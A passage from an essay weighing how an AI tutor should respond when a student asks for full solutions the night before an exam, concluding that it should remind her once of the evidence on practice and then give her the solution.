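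Refusing is easier to defend if she told the tutor three weeks ago not to give her answers even if she later asked for them, because the tutor would then be holding her to her own plan. But her earlier wish doesn't automatically outweigh her present one. She may be giving in to temptation, as in Shirali's model, or she may know something tonight that she didn't know then, such as how many topics are left.

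**The tutor tells her what the evidence suggests and lets her choose.** It could explain that people usually remember more if they try a problem before seeing the solution, although most of the evidence comes from tests taken days later. It then offers her a hint or the full solution.

This may not change what she does. In Yan's experiments, an explanation alone changed few minds, and more people changed their minds when they could also see which schedule produced which score. A tutor could make a similar comparison by giving her solutions to some problems and hints for others, then testing her on new problems a few days later. That would be useful three weeks before the exam, but there is no time for it tonight. A reminder can also become a nuisance if the tutor repeats it for every problem.

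Still, for a student working on her own, this is the best of the three policies. It addresses a mistake she may be making about how to prepare, and leaves her to decide how much the exam matters compared with a night's sleep. The tutor should give the reminder once. If she still wants the answer, it should give her the full solution and offer a similar problem to try without help.
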